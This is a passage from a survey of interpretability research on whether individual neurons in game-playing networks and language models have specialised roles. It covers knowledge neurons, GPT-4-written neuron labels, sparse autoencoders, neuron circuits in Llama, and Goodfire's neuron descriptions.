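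Many of the weights between the channels can be interpreted because the channels themselves have readable meanings. The weights from a "box right" channel to itself extend the planned path one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Weights between channels for different directions make those channels suppress one another, so that only the stronger of two competing plans stays active. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights between the "down" and "right" channels on a level with two equally good routes, both plans stayed active.

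They also used this account to improve the network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 grids. On a 40-by-40 level, its plans faded after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 extended the plans, and the network solved the level. A mistaken account of those weights would probably not have suggested such a simple fix.

The result also held in four more networks that Taufeeque and colleagues trained from different random starting weights. Each had between 28 and 36 planning channels, compared with 38 in the original network by the same counting method. Their path-extending weights were also similar to the original's. All five networks share one architecture and play the same game, so other designs may plan differently.

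Du's findings have had no comparable check. They come from a forum post about a single network, and no replication seems to have been published, apart from related work on the other three ladder directions in the same network. Du suggested examining smaller and earlier versions of Leela Zero, some of which could not read ladders at all. The case would be considerably stronger if channel 118 took on its role just as the program learned to read ladders. Another Go network might instead spread the same signal over a dozen channels.

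## Single neurons in language models

Language models have far more neurons than game-playing networks. GPT-2 XL, which is small by current standards, has 307,200. Researchers also have no rules of play to check these neurons against. Changing one word can alter a sentence's grammar, tone and subject at once, so isolating what a neuron responds to is harder than with a Go board.

### How a neuron reads and writes

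A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream. The neurons are the hidden units of the MLP layers, also known as feed-forward layers. At each token, a neuron computes its activation from the stream and then adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by that activation, back into the stream. If h is the stream, γ a rescaling step, r the neuron's reading weights, b its bias and w its writing weights, then

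a = f(r · γ(h) + b)

change to the stream = a · w

Suppose the stream is (2, 0, 1), the reading weights are (1, −1, 1) and the bias is −1. If we leave out the rescaling and use a ReLU, the activation is 2 − 0 + 1 − 1 = 2. If the writing weights are (0, 0.5, −0.2), the neuron adds (0, 1, −0.4), and the stream becomes (2, 1, 0.6). Many models use a smoother function than the ReLU, but the principle is the same.

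A neuron processes one token at a time, but attention layers have usually already copied information from earlier tokens into that token's residual stream. A neuron can therefore respond to the word "return" in one programming language but not in another.

Researchers can also work out what a neuron does from its writing weights. Multiplying these weights by the matrix that converts the final stream into scores for each token gives the neuron's direct effect on the next word. In their 2023 probing study, Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons that fire on sentence-ending punctuation. As expected, these neurons make most capitalised tokens more likely and most lower-case ones less likely. But the lower-case tokens that gained most included "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that the neurons also help to produce web addresses, a role that recording which inputs activate them would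 not have revealed.

### A unit for sentiment

The best-known single unit in a language model comes from a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network with 4,096 units on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. They trained it only to predict the next byte of text, roughly the next character, without labels showing whether a review was favourable.

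They then trained simple classifiers on the network's units to detect sentiment, and noticed that one unit contributed far more than the others. Applying a single cut-off to that unit correctly classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. A classifier that used all 4,096 units scored 92.88%, only 0.58 percentage points higher. In the terms of sparse probing, the single-unit classifier is a probe with k = 1.

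The unit also affects what the network writes. The network generated favourable reviews when Radford and colleagues fixed the unit's value at 1, and unfavourable ones when they fixed it at −1. Some of the unfavourable reviews contained favourable sentences, possibly because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The evidence is a small set of sample texts, with no comparison to fixing other units.

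This is strong evidence of selectivity and reasonable evidence that the unit can control the output. It is weaker evidence of exclusivity, because Radford and colleagues did not report how well the other 4,095 units could classify reviews without the sentiment unit. Adding those units to the sentiment unit would barely improve the score even if several of them carried the same information.

They offer two possible reasons why sentiment ended up in one unit. Knowing a reviewer's opinion helps a great deal in predicting the rest of the review. Also, the gates that control what this kind of network stores act on each unit separately, which gives the units a privileged basis. Both are reasons to doubt that the result applies to a transformer trained on all kinds of text.

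### French text and "social security"

Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for over 100 features on seven transformers from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Features of a whole passage, such as its language, often seemed to have a dedicated neuron, mostly in the middle layers. One neuron fired on French text and very little else. Another fired on "return" only in code written in the programming language Go.

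They also fixed these neurons at zero and measured the change in the models' loss, or prediction error. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, removing the French neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% and barely affected other kinds of text. In the largest model, which has about 524,000, removing a single neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The larger model may have more neurons that carry the same information, in which case its French neuron is just as selective but matters much less.

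The French neuron also has exceptions. It fires on French names in text that isn't French, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that it could respond to other things too rare to appear in a random sample. A similar problem arose with a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers. It distinguished titles from random text almost perfectly, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which are too rare in random text to affect that result.

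The results were very different in early layers, where Gurnee and colleagues probed for 21 pairs of words that mean something different together than apart, such as "social security". For each pair, they found many neurons whose activations separated it almost perfectly from pairs sharing only one of the two words. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons fired for many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors", but in a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on part of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

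The model can still identify a word pair by combining neurons. Suppose three neurons each output 3 for "social security" and 4 for a hundred other phrases, but none of those other phrases activates more than one of the three. Their sum is 9 for "social security" and at most 4 for anything else, so a cut-off at 6 separates them. Gurnee and colleagues found almost exactly this pattern in three real neurons. The code avoids the ambiguity of the cat and dog patterns because only one word pair can end at any given token.

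"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" interprets its findings in Pythia, a family of real language models, as superposition, and the weights provide some indirect support. Toy models use negative biases to suppress interference between overlapping features. In Pythia, neurons with large input weights and strongly negative biases are much more common in roughly the first quarter of the layers than in later ones.

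A feature spread over several neurons isn't necessarily in superposition, though. A model might represent "athlete" with separate neurons for footballers, baseball players and so on. A probe for athletes would then do badly with one neuron and well with several, even if every neuron were specialised. That explanation doesn't fit the "social security" neurons, because each responds to a mix of unrelated phrases.

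### Neurons for facts

A more ambitious claim is that particular neurons store particular facts. It builds on a proposal by Mor Geva and colleagues that an MLP layer works like a lookup table. In their account, a neuron's reading weights are a key that matches certain inputs, and its writing weights are the value the model retrieves when the key matches.

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for such neurons in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. It has 12 MLP layers of 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in all. Given a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they scored each neuron by its effect on the probability P of the correct answer. If the neuron's normal activation is v, its score is

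score = v × ∫₀¹ P′(αv) dα

where P′ is the rate at which the probability changes with the activation. The formula raises the neuron gradually from zero to its normal value and adds up the changes in probability along the way. As written, the total is simply P(v) − P(0). If the probability of "Dublin" is 0.30 normally and 0.20 with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.10. In practice, Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps.

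A neuron's high score on one prompt might reflect the prompt's wording or grammar, so the researchers used several differently worded prompts for each fact, about nine on average, and kept only neurons that scored highly on most of them. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, which is less striking than it looks because they adjusted the cut-off for each relation (such as "capital of") until the average was between two and five.

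They then altered these neurons and compared the results with those for neurons chosen by activation alone.

| Change | Neurons chosen by attribution | Neurons chosen by activation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Activation set to zero | correct answer 29.03% less probable | 1.47% less probable |
| Activation doubled | correct answer 31.17% more probable | 1.27% less probable |

The result in the first row partly follows from the method, which selects neurons whose removal lowers the probability. The second row is more informative, as is a test on web sentences that Dai and colleagues had not used to choose the neurons. In that test, the neurons' average activation was 0.485 for sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, with the answer hidden, and 0.019 for sentences that mentioned only the first part.

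Different facts can share neurons. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts about different relations. Some of the neurons may therefore represent the relation "capital of" more than the specific fact that Dublin is a capital.

Dai and colleagues also tried to rewrite facts by editing the writing weights of about four neurons. They subtracted the model's representation of the old answer and added eight times its representation of a new one. The new answer became the model's first choice in 34.4% of cases. The same change to an equal number of random neurons never succeeded.

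Random neurons are a weak control here. Adding "Rome" to a neuron's writing weights promotes "Rome" only when the neuron is active, and most random neurons are presumably close to zero on any given prompt. Neurons as active on the prompt as the selected ones would have made a fairer comparison. The edit could also succeed even if the selected neurons never stored the old answer, because it supplies the new answer itself.

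In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same attribution method to grammar. They used sentences in which "this" or "that" must go with a singular noun and "these" or "those" with a plural one. In BERT, the method picked out one neuron for all the plural cases and another for most of the singular ones. Grammatical number was therefore about as easy to localise as facts, and its neurons were in the same upper layers.

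Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely, including some that were not used to find the neuron, such as "several" and "both". It also made "scattered" less likely, a word that appears more often with plurals but can describe something singular, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar, and that MLP neurons in general hold "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge.

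Niu and colleagues' other main objection is that the neurons rarely determine the answer. Suppressing them changed the model's choice between the correct and incorrect word in at most 5.2% of cases. This is compatible with Dai and colleagues' 29% drop in the correct answer's probability, because a fall from 0.60 to 0.43, for example, may still leave that answer the most likely. Niu and colleagues also cite tests by Yao and others in which editing knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

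ROME, a stronger method that edits the weights of an MLP layer, had similar problems. After one edit, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". A person who believed that Rome was the capital of Canada would complete both sentences consistently. After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain.

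Despite the inconsistency, the model may still store facts about capitals, with a separate copy of each fact for each direction and phrasing. But even then, no small group of neurons would hold the fact on its own. The rebuttal is therefore convincing against the idea that a fact has a single location, but less convincing against the idea that these neurons have roles. A neuron that reliably favours plural words is still fairly specialised, even if its role doesn't match a rule of grammar.

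Showing that suppressing a neuron does little damage to other facts isn't enough to establish its role either. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) compared several ways of selecting knowledge neurons in models that handle both images and text. The method that best preserved other knowledge was also less effective at suppressing the target knowledge, so other facts may have survived only because the selected neurons had little effect overall.

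### One neuron, three meanings

The work on facts looked for neurons that fit a chosen role, but other researchers have started with a neuron and tried to label it. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that such labels can be badly wrong when the text used to find them comes from only one source.

They collected 624,712 sentences from four sources and found which ones activated each neuron most strongly. For neuron 221, the top questions from the website Quora asked about the meanings of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels involved characters taking out objects such as a document or a business card. Each source suggested a clear but different role for the neuron.

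To check whether this was specific to one neuron, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether each set was random or made up of the sentences with the strongest activations.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---:|
| Strongest activations of a neuron | 80% |
| Strongest activations of a random direction | 82% |
| Random sentences | 14% |

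Neurons were no more meaningful than random directions on this test, and each averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the way BERT groups sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and each source occupies its own region of the space. The sentences from a given source that lie furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and to have something in common.

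Their "neurons", however, are the 768 coordinates of BERT's final hidden state, not units inside an MLP layer. That state in principle has no privileged basis, so the comparison with random directions tells us little about MLP neurons. The warning about using a single source of text still applies to MLP neurons, as the neuron for "prime factors" and "Schönhe" showed.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons which promote one particular next word should behave more consistently than others, because their role depends on their output. In its experiments, the prompts that most strongly activated each neuron came from at least two different parts of a large, varied collection of text. This supports the argument, but two sources are a weak test, since neuron 221 had a different pattern in each of three.

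### Labels written by GPT-4

GPT-2 XL has hundreds of thousands of neurons, too many to label by hand. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to label them all. The original idea came from Cammarata, who later argued that networks are already clean.

The method has three steps. First, GPT-4 receives text and the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short explanation, such as "days of the week". Next, GPT-4 receives the explanation and other text, without the activations, and predicts how strongly the neuron will fire on each token. Finally, a program calculates the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

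Most scores were low. According to OpenAI's summary of the same title, over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people. A low score can mean that GPT-4 failed to find a good explanation, that the neuron has several unrelated roles, or that it has one role that is hard to put into words. The scores therefore don't measure how many neurons are specialised.

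OpenAI later announced, in a notice reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, that it had mistakenly run GPT-2 with a slightly different activation function from the original. The model behaved very similarly, but the activations given to GPT-4 differed slightly from those of the original model.

High scores are unreliable too. EleutherAI, a research group, points out that this way of scoring favours explanations that are too broad. For example, a neuron might fire on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" covers every activation but also predicts many that never happen, and these false predictions may hardly lower its score.

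Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. The score uses only ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001" but the neuron responds only to 2000. If one excerpt in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random excerpts mentions it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so this half-wrong explanation would nearly always get a perfect score.

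One study tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-4 explanations of neurons that had scored at least 0.8. For each, it generated sentences containing words that matched the explanation, and separately collected text that activated the neuron. The neurons fired on 64% of the matching words, and the explanations covered 50% of the text that made the neurons fire. The combined F1 score was 0.56 out of 1. Explanations paired with random neurons scored 0.00, so GPT-4's explanations contained real information, but they were wrong very often even for the 0.6% of neurons with the highest-scoring explanations. For instance, a neuron explained as "days of the week" did not fire on one "Thursday" and did fire in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

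This test may be too harsh because it counts any activation above zero, however small, so a label that describes all of a neuron's strong activations can still score badly. The arguments about curve detectors and Cammarata's clean neurons involve the same disagreement over weak activations.

Huang and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether text matched an explanation. Some probes used the neurons whose labels were closest to that explanation, and others used random neurons from the same layer.

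| Neurons available to the probe | F1 with matching labels | F1 with random neurons |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

A single labelled neuron is about twice as good as a single random one, but with 16 neurons the difference nearly disappears. Much of the information about a concept is therefore available from neurons not labelled for it, as expected if representations are distributed.

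The results were worse when Huang and colleagues intervened using activation patching on tasks that depend on a concept, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". If certain neurons represent the year, giving them the activations they have when the year is 2000 should change the answer to 2001. They tried this with neurons whose labels named the relevant concept, with random neurons, and with neurons whose activations they had found to track the concept in the test sentences.

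The labelled neurons did no better than random ones on most tasks, with labels about numbers the only exception. Neurons chosen by their activations did far better than either, so the failure lies largely in the labels rather than the neurons. But the effect required hundreds of neurons. In the first layer, the best-matching 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the effect. Changing a single neuron did not change the answer in any task tested.

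Single neurons can matter more in other settings. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing one neuron from the group that copies names severely disrupted the copying. The tasks Huang and colleagues chose, such as comparing two years or recalling a capital, may rely on information spread across many neurons. Their result is good evidence against using the labels GPT-4 gave neurons in 2023 to decide which neurons to edit, but it doesn't show how often a single neuron is important.

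### The same neuron in another model

A neuron's label would be easier to trust if training the same kind of model again produced the same neuron. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) tested this with five GPT-2 models that differed in their random starting weights. Neurons are numbered arbitrarily, so the study compared the activations of every pair of neurons from different models over 100 million tokens, looking for pairs that consistently fired on the same text.

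Only 1% to 5% of neurons had such a counterpart. These "universal" neurons usually had clear interpretations and fell into a few families. Some switched off attention heads, some made the model more or less certain about the next token, and some raised or lowered the probability of a whole set of tokens.

The low percentage suggests that the exact role of most neurons depends on chance differences in training, but it doesn't mean that they have no role. One model might have a single neuron for French, while another has one for French nouns and one for French verbs. None of the three would closely match a neuron in the other model, although all would be specialised and both models would represent French. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare groups of neurons as well as pairs.

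*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five such models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and became steadily more common, especially in the deeper layers, and over 80% remained universal at later stages. Removing them significantly increased the models' loss, and those in the first layer had a disproportionate effect on the output. The first-layer neurons' larger effect may be partly due to their position, since removing units from early layers also did the most damage in the image networks that Morcos and colleagues studied.

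## Neurons compared with learned features as units of explanation

GPT-4's labels for single neurons were so often wrong that many researchers attributed the errors to the neurons themselves. If a model represents features as overlapping directions, as the superposition hypothesis holds, each neuron takes part in many features and no short label will fit it. Labelling the directions would be better, but researchers have to find them first, and since 2023 they have usually done this with sparse autoencoders.

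### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns from the activations of the first. Its encoder turns a list of activations, x, into a longer list of feature activations, f, and its decoder tries to rebuild the original list:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b₁) + b₂)

x′ = W_dec f + b₁

Each column of the matrix W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training reduces

loss = (length of x − x′)² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ)

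The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which raises the loss when many features are active at once. The designer chooses the penalty's strength, λ.

Without the penalty, an autoencoder with more features than the layer has neurons could reconstruct the same activations in many ways. Suppose a layer has two activations per photograph, and the autoencoder has learned three directions of length 1: snow at (1, 0), sand at (−0.5, 0.87) and wedding dresses at (−0.5, −0.87). Sand at strength 2 gives activations of (−1, 1.74). Equal amounts of the three directions cancel out, so snow at 1, sand at 3 and dresses at 1 give the same activations. Both combinations reconstruct the activations exactly, but the penalty is 2λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours the one with a single feature. This method relies on the assumption that few features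 are present at once, and if a photograph really contained all three in those amounts, the autoencoder would represent it as sand alone.

In 2023, Anthropic applied the method to a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* reports that the layer yielded more than 4,000 features representing things such as DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Human raters found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons, and artificially activating a feature changed the model's text in predictable ways.

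Finding more features than units is weaker evidence for superposition than it seems, because researchers choose the length of f before training. Anthropic trained versions with anything from 512 to 131,072 features, so the figure of 4,000 doesn't measure how many features the layer has.

### Where learned features fall short

The autoencoder's most basic fault is that its reconstruction x′ never quite equals x. The penalty causes some of the error. In the example above, reporting sand at strength f gives a loss of (2 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 2 − λ/2, so if λ is 0.2, the autoencoder reports 1.9 instead of 2. A more serious error comes from whatever the features fail to capture. When OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions in 2024, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Arora and colleagues point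 out that an explanation built from features has to include the difference between x and x′ as an error term that nobody can interpret.

Another fault is feature splitting. A single snow feature in a small dictionary may become separate features for fresh snow, slush and ski slopes in a larger one. What counts as one feature then depends partly on dictionary size. Plaut and McClelland raised much the same difficulty about what counts as one thing.

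Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose one feature stands for words that begin with S and another for the word "snake", with directions at right angles. Describing "snake" takes both features at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the autoencoder tilts the snake feature's direction halfway towards the S feature's, it can describe the word with the snake feature alone at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The S feature then stays off for "snake", but someone who looked only at the words that activate it would mistake it for a perfect detector of initial S.

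Researchers might tolerate these faults if the features were useful, but comparisons published in 2025 were disappointing. Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and others found that even simple baselines steered language models better than autoencoder features did. (Wu and Arora later led the study of neurons described below.) Kantamneni and others found that autoencoder features gave no consistent advantage over ordinary probes. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that simple probes detected harmful requests better than autoencoder features did, and cut back its work on autoencoders.

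These comparisons favour methods that start from labelled examples. A probe for harmful requests is trained on examples of them, whereas an autoencoder gets no labels and could find something nobody had thought to look for. Still, if a feature were one of the model's working parts, one would expect it to be useful for controlling the model's behaviour.

*God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a layman's guide to the field, adds that different teams got different features from the same model. Features that had seemed precise also turned out to be vague. One that researchers took to mean "God" might respond to any religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

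Some researchers have kept the idea of learned features but tied them more closely to neurons. Shafran, Geiger and Geva, in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, argue that autoencoders often do badly in causal tests because nothing ties what they learn to the model's own computations. Their alternative splits an MLP layer's activations directly into features, each made of a group of neurons. The subtitle of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) goes further, calling many learned features "neurons in disguise". (A transcoder is a relative of the autoencoder that imitates what an MLP layer does, from its input to its output, using sparsely active features.)

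### A second trial for neurons

Arora and colleagues suspected that earlier comparisons had been unfair to neurons. They mainly tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Each example pairs the start of a sentence with an altered version that needs the other verb form.

| Original | Verb | Altered version | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | The parent | is |
| The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
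| The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

For each of the four patterns, the researchers used 300 pairs to find a circuit, a small set of components that accounts for the model's choice of verb, and tested the circuit on 40 other pairs. They measured the choice by m, the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the incorrect one.

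To test a circuit, they fixed every neuron outside it at its average activation and let the rest of the model run normally. To test what the circuit leaves out, they did the reverse, fixing only the neurons inside it. The two results give two measures:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m of the full model − m with no neurons)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m of the full model − m with no neurons)

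"No neurons" means that every neuron is set to its average. Suppose the full model scores "are" 4 points above "is", and the model with no neurons scores it 0.5 points above. If the circuit alone gives 3.65 points, its faithfulness is (3.65 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5), or 0.9. If the model without the circuit gives 0.85 points, completeness is (0.85 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5), or 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0, because removing it should leave only the 0.5 points that the model gives with no neurons.

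Both measures are necessary because two neurons can have the same function. If either one is enough, a circuit with only one of them can score 1 for faithfulness. But the other neuron still works when that circuit is removed, so completeness is also 1, which shows that the circuit is missing something.

### Activations instead of outputs

Earlier comparisons wrongly treated the 4,096 outputs of an MLP layer in this model as its neurons. The neurons are the layer's 14,336 units, whose contributions to the residual stream add up to those outputs. A single active unit can change nearly all of the outputs, so describing what it does takes many output values but only one activation.

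Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of outputs. They suggest this is because activations, unlike outputs, have a privileged basis.

This change closed most of the gap between neurons and autoencoder features. The rest of the gap depended on how the researchers chose neurons for the circuit. They could not test every possible set, so they gave each neuron an attribution score, an estimate of how much it contributes to m, and chose the neurons with the highest scores.

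They began with integrated gradients, the method Dai and colleagues had used to find neurons for facts. They moved the neuron's value in steps from its value on the altered sentence, rather than from zero, to its value on the original. The method is slow, requiring ten backward passes through the model here, and noisy in deep networks.

They then switched to relevance patching, or RelP, which needs only one backward pass. To calculate slopes, RelP replaces the curved parts of the model with straight lines. Llama's units use the function x · σ(x), where σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At x = 2, σ is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The true slope there is 1.09, so multiplying the input by the slope would give 2 × 1.09 = 2.18, which is more than the whole output. RelP holds σ at 0.88, which gives 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, the same as the output. Where the model multiplies two numbers that both depend on the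 same input, RelP also halves the slope, because each number would otherwise get credit for the whole product.

With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons were almost perfectly faithful and complete, and neurons did as well as autoencoder features. The researchers used the linear approximation only to choose the neurons and ran all the tests on the original model, so errors in the approximation could not inflate the results.

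The evidence that neurons fully match learned features comes mainly from one grammatical task in one model. In two Gemma 2 models, circuits of activations were again far smaller than circuits of outputs, but Arora and colleagues describe them only as approaching or competitive with circuits of autoencoder features. In other networks, directions other than individual neurons may be better units of explanation. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, the most important principal components (directions along which the activations vary most) gave more complete explanations than the most important neurons and were easier for people to interpret.

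### Sparse but spread out

Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two nodes. The model has 458,752 neurons, so a five-token sentence such as "The secretaries near the cars" has about 2.3 million possible nodes. The circuit needs 200 of them, or roughly one in 11,000.

But 200 neurons is a lot for one of the simplest facts of English grammar. If the full model preferred the correct verb by 4 points and 200 neurons contributed equally, each would add 0.02 points, and removing any one would have no visible effect. Real contributions are more uneven, but no neuron in such a circuit has to be "the plural neuron". This fits Niu and colleagues' results in BERT, where one neuron seemed to track plurals but suppressing it rarely changed the model's choice of word.

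Arora and colleagues examined a 500-node circuit for sentences like the one about the secretaries. At the subject and the preposition after it, most of the important neurons were in the middle layers and responded to whether the noun was singular or plural. At the last noun before the verb, most were in very late layers and related to the form of the verb that should follow. The circuit thus seems to divide the work between groups of many neurons.

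The connections are less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers removed the weakest connections between them. The best method needed about 100,000 connections to exceed a faithfulness of 80%, which is too many for anyone to follow, whereas a list of 200 neurons is short enough to read.

The result therefore concerns whether neurons or learned features give the shorter description, and leaves open whether any single unit stands for one concept. Autoencoder features did about as well as neurons on this task, so neither provided a single unit for grammatical number. A small active group within a very large population is a sparse code, not a localist one. The test scored the neurons only on choosing a verb, so any of them could also have had other functions in other kinds of text.

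### From Dallas to Austin

Individual neurons can matter much more in a task that passes through a bottleneck. Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the same model answers 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to identify the state, Texas, and then its capital, Austin. Anthropic had used a kind of transcoder to study this task in another model, and found separate features for each step.

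For the Dallas question, the automatic method selected 257 neurons. Using descriptions that a language model had already written for them, the researchers picked out 23 with especially clear meanings and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | Effect of changing the group |
|---|---:|---|
| Capital | 6 | changed the top answer |
| State | 6 | did not change the top answer |
| Dallas | 2 | changed the top answer |
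| Texas | 2 | changed the top answer to another state's capital when suppressed |
| Say a capital | 4 | changed the top answer |
| Say Austin | 3 | changed the top answer |

They multiplied each group's activations by a fixed number between −4 and 4. With the Texas group suppressed, the model still named a capital, but of the wrong state. This is good evidence that the group's two neurons carry the intermediate step. The groups also match the ones Anthropic had found, even though Anthropic used a different model and different units.

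Neuron 8079 in layer 23, whose description mentions the word "is" in text about state capitals, had an even broader effect. For most questions in the set, rescaling this neuron alone could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

This is better evidence for a specialised neuron than almost anything in Huang and colleagues' study, where changing a single neuron never changed an answer. But the neuron favours capitals as a type of answer, while other neurons determine which capital. The clear picture also depends on how the neurons were selected. The 23 neurons are only 9% of the 257, and the researchers chose them partly because they were easy to describe, after setting aside 12 others by hand.

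Arora and colleagues admit that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They want a principled way to group the neurons and better automatic descriptions of them. Both would be just as necessary with autoencoder features, but using neurons avoids training a second network and the error it introduces.

### Goodfire's descriptions

Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire tried to supply the better descriptions. Goodfire has a stake in the answer, since its business is interpretability and, according to IBTimes UK, it was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026. The study, a companion to Cammarata's essay on clean networks, examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer in such a model has many separate MLPs, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them.

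Goodfire first claims that the neurons are sparse. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero increased the model's loss by only 2.9%, so at any moment the model relies mostly on a small minority of strong activations. The weakest activations differ from one piece of text to the next, so the result doesn't show that 92.2% of the neurons are dispensable. It does support judging neurons mainly by their strong activations, as Cammarata had argued. But an average loss can hide large damage to rare abilities, just as overall accuracy hid the damage to image networks' recognition of youth hostels and waterfalls.

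The second claim concerns what Goodfire calls modes. The company traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped the neuron's activations by these connections rather than by whether the texts that excite it look alike. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. By this standard, a neuron can respond to texts on different subjects and still have one role, provided the surrounding circuit treats them alike. The standard is reasonable, but people can still disagree about what counts as one circuit, just as they can about what counts as one subject.

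The best-known figure concerns the third claim. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. A second model, the judge, then used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire on a given passage, and was right 95% of the time.

The judge only had to distinguish passages in which the neuron fired from random text. A random passage is very unlikely to mention Colorado, so the description "places in the American West" would do almost as well as "Colorado", even though it is much too broad. A harder test would use near misses, such as passages about Utah. Huang and colleagues had criticised the scoring of GPT-4's labels on the same grounds.

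A judge with 95% accuracy could still be wrong about most of the passages it flags in ordinary text, where most neurons rarely fire strongly. As with the Monarch unit, false alarms can outnumber correct ones when activations are rare. If a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage, only about 2% of the passages it flags would be right. That share would be much higher if most of the judge's errors were missed activations instead of false alarms, but the accuracy figure alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

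Two other tests of the descriptions are more demanding. In one, a model used a description to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token, and the researchers replaced the real values with the simulated ones. This reversed 73% of the damage that the best possible simulation could reverse. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.10 and the best possible simulation reduced it by 0.08, Goodfire's would reduce it by about 0.058. In the other test, a model used the descriptions to write new text, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. This rules out descriptions that fit only the examples used to write them, but it tests only a neuron's strongest activations, so a text about Colorado could produce a record activation without showing whether the neuron also responds to tornadoes.

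### Checks from outside

Nobody outside Goodfire appears to have repeated the 95% measurement. A pseudonymous critic, testingthewaters (2026), praises the work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* but asks which texts it used. The critic would like the descriptions tested on gibberish, on attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The choice of texts matters because a description that works on familiar text may fail on the unusual inputs that people want explained.

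Separate work on another model supports part of Goodfire's general picture. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

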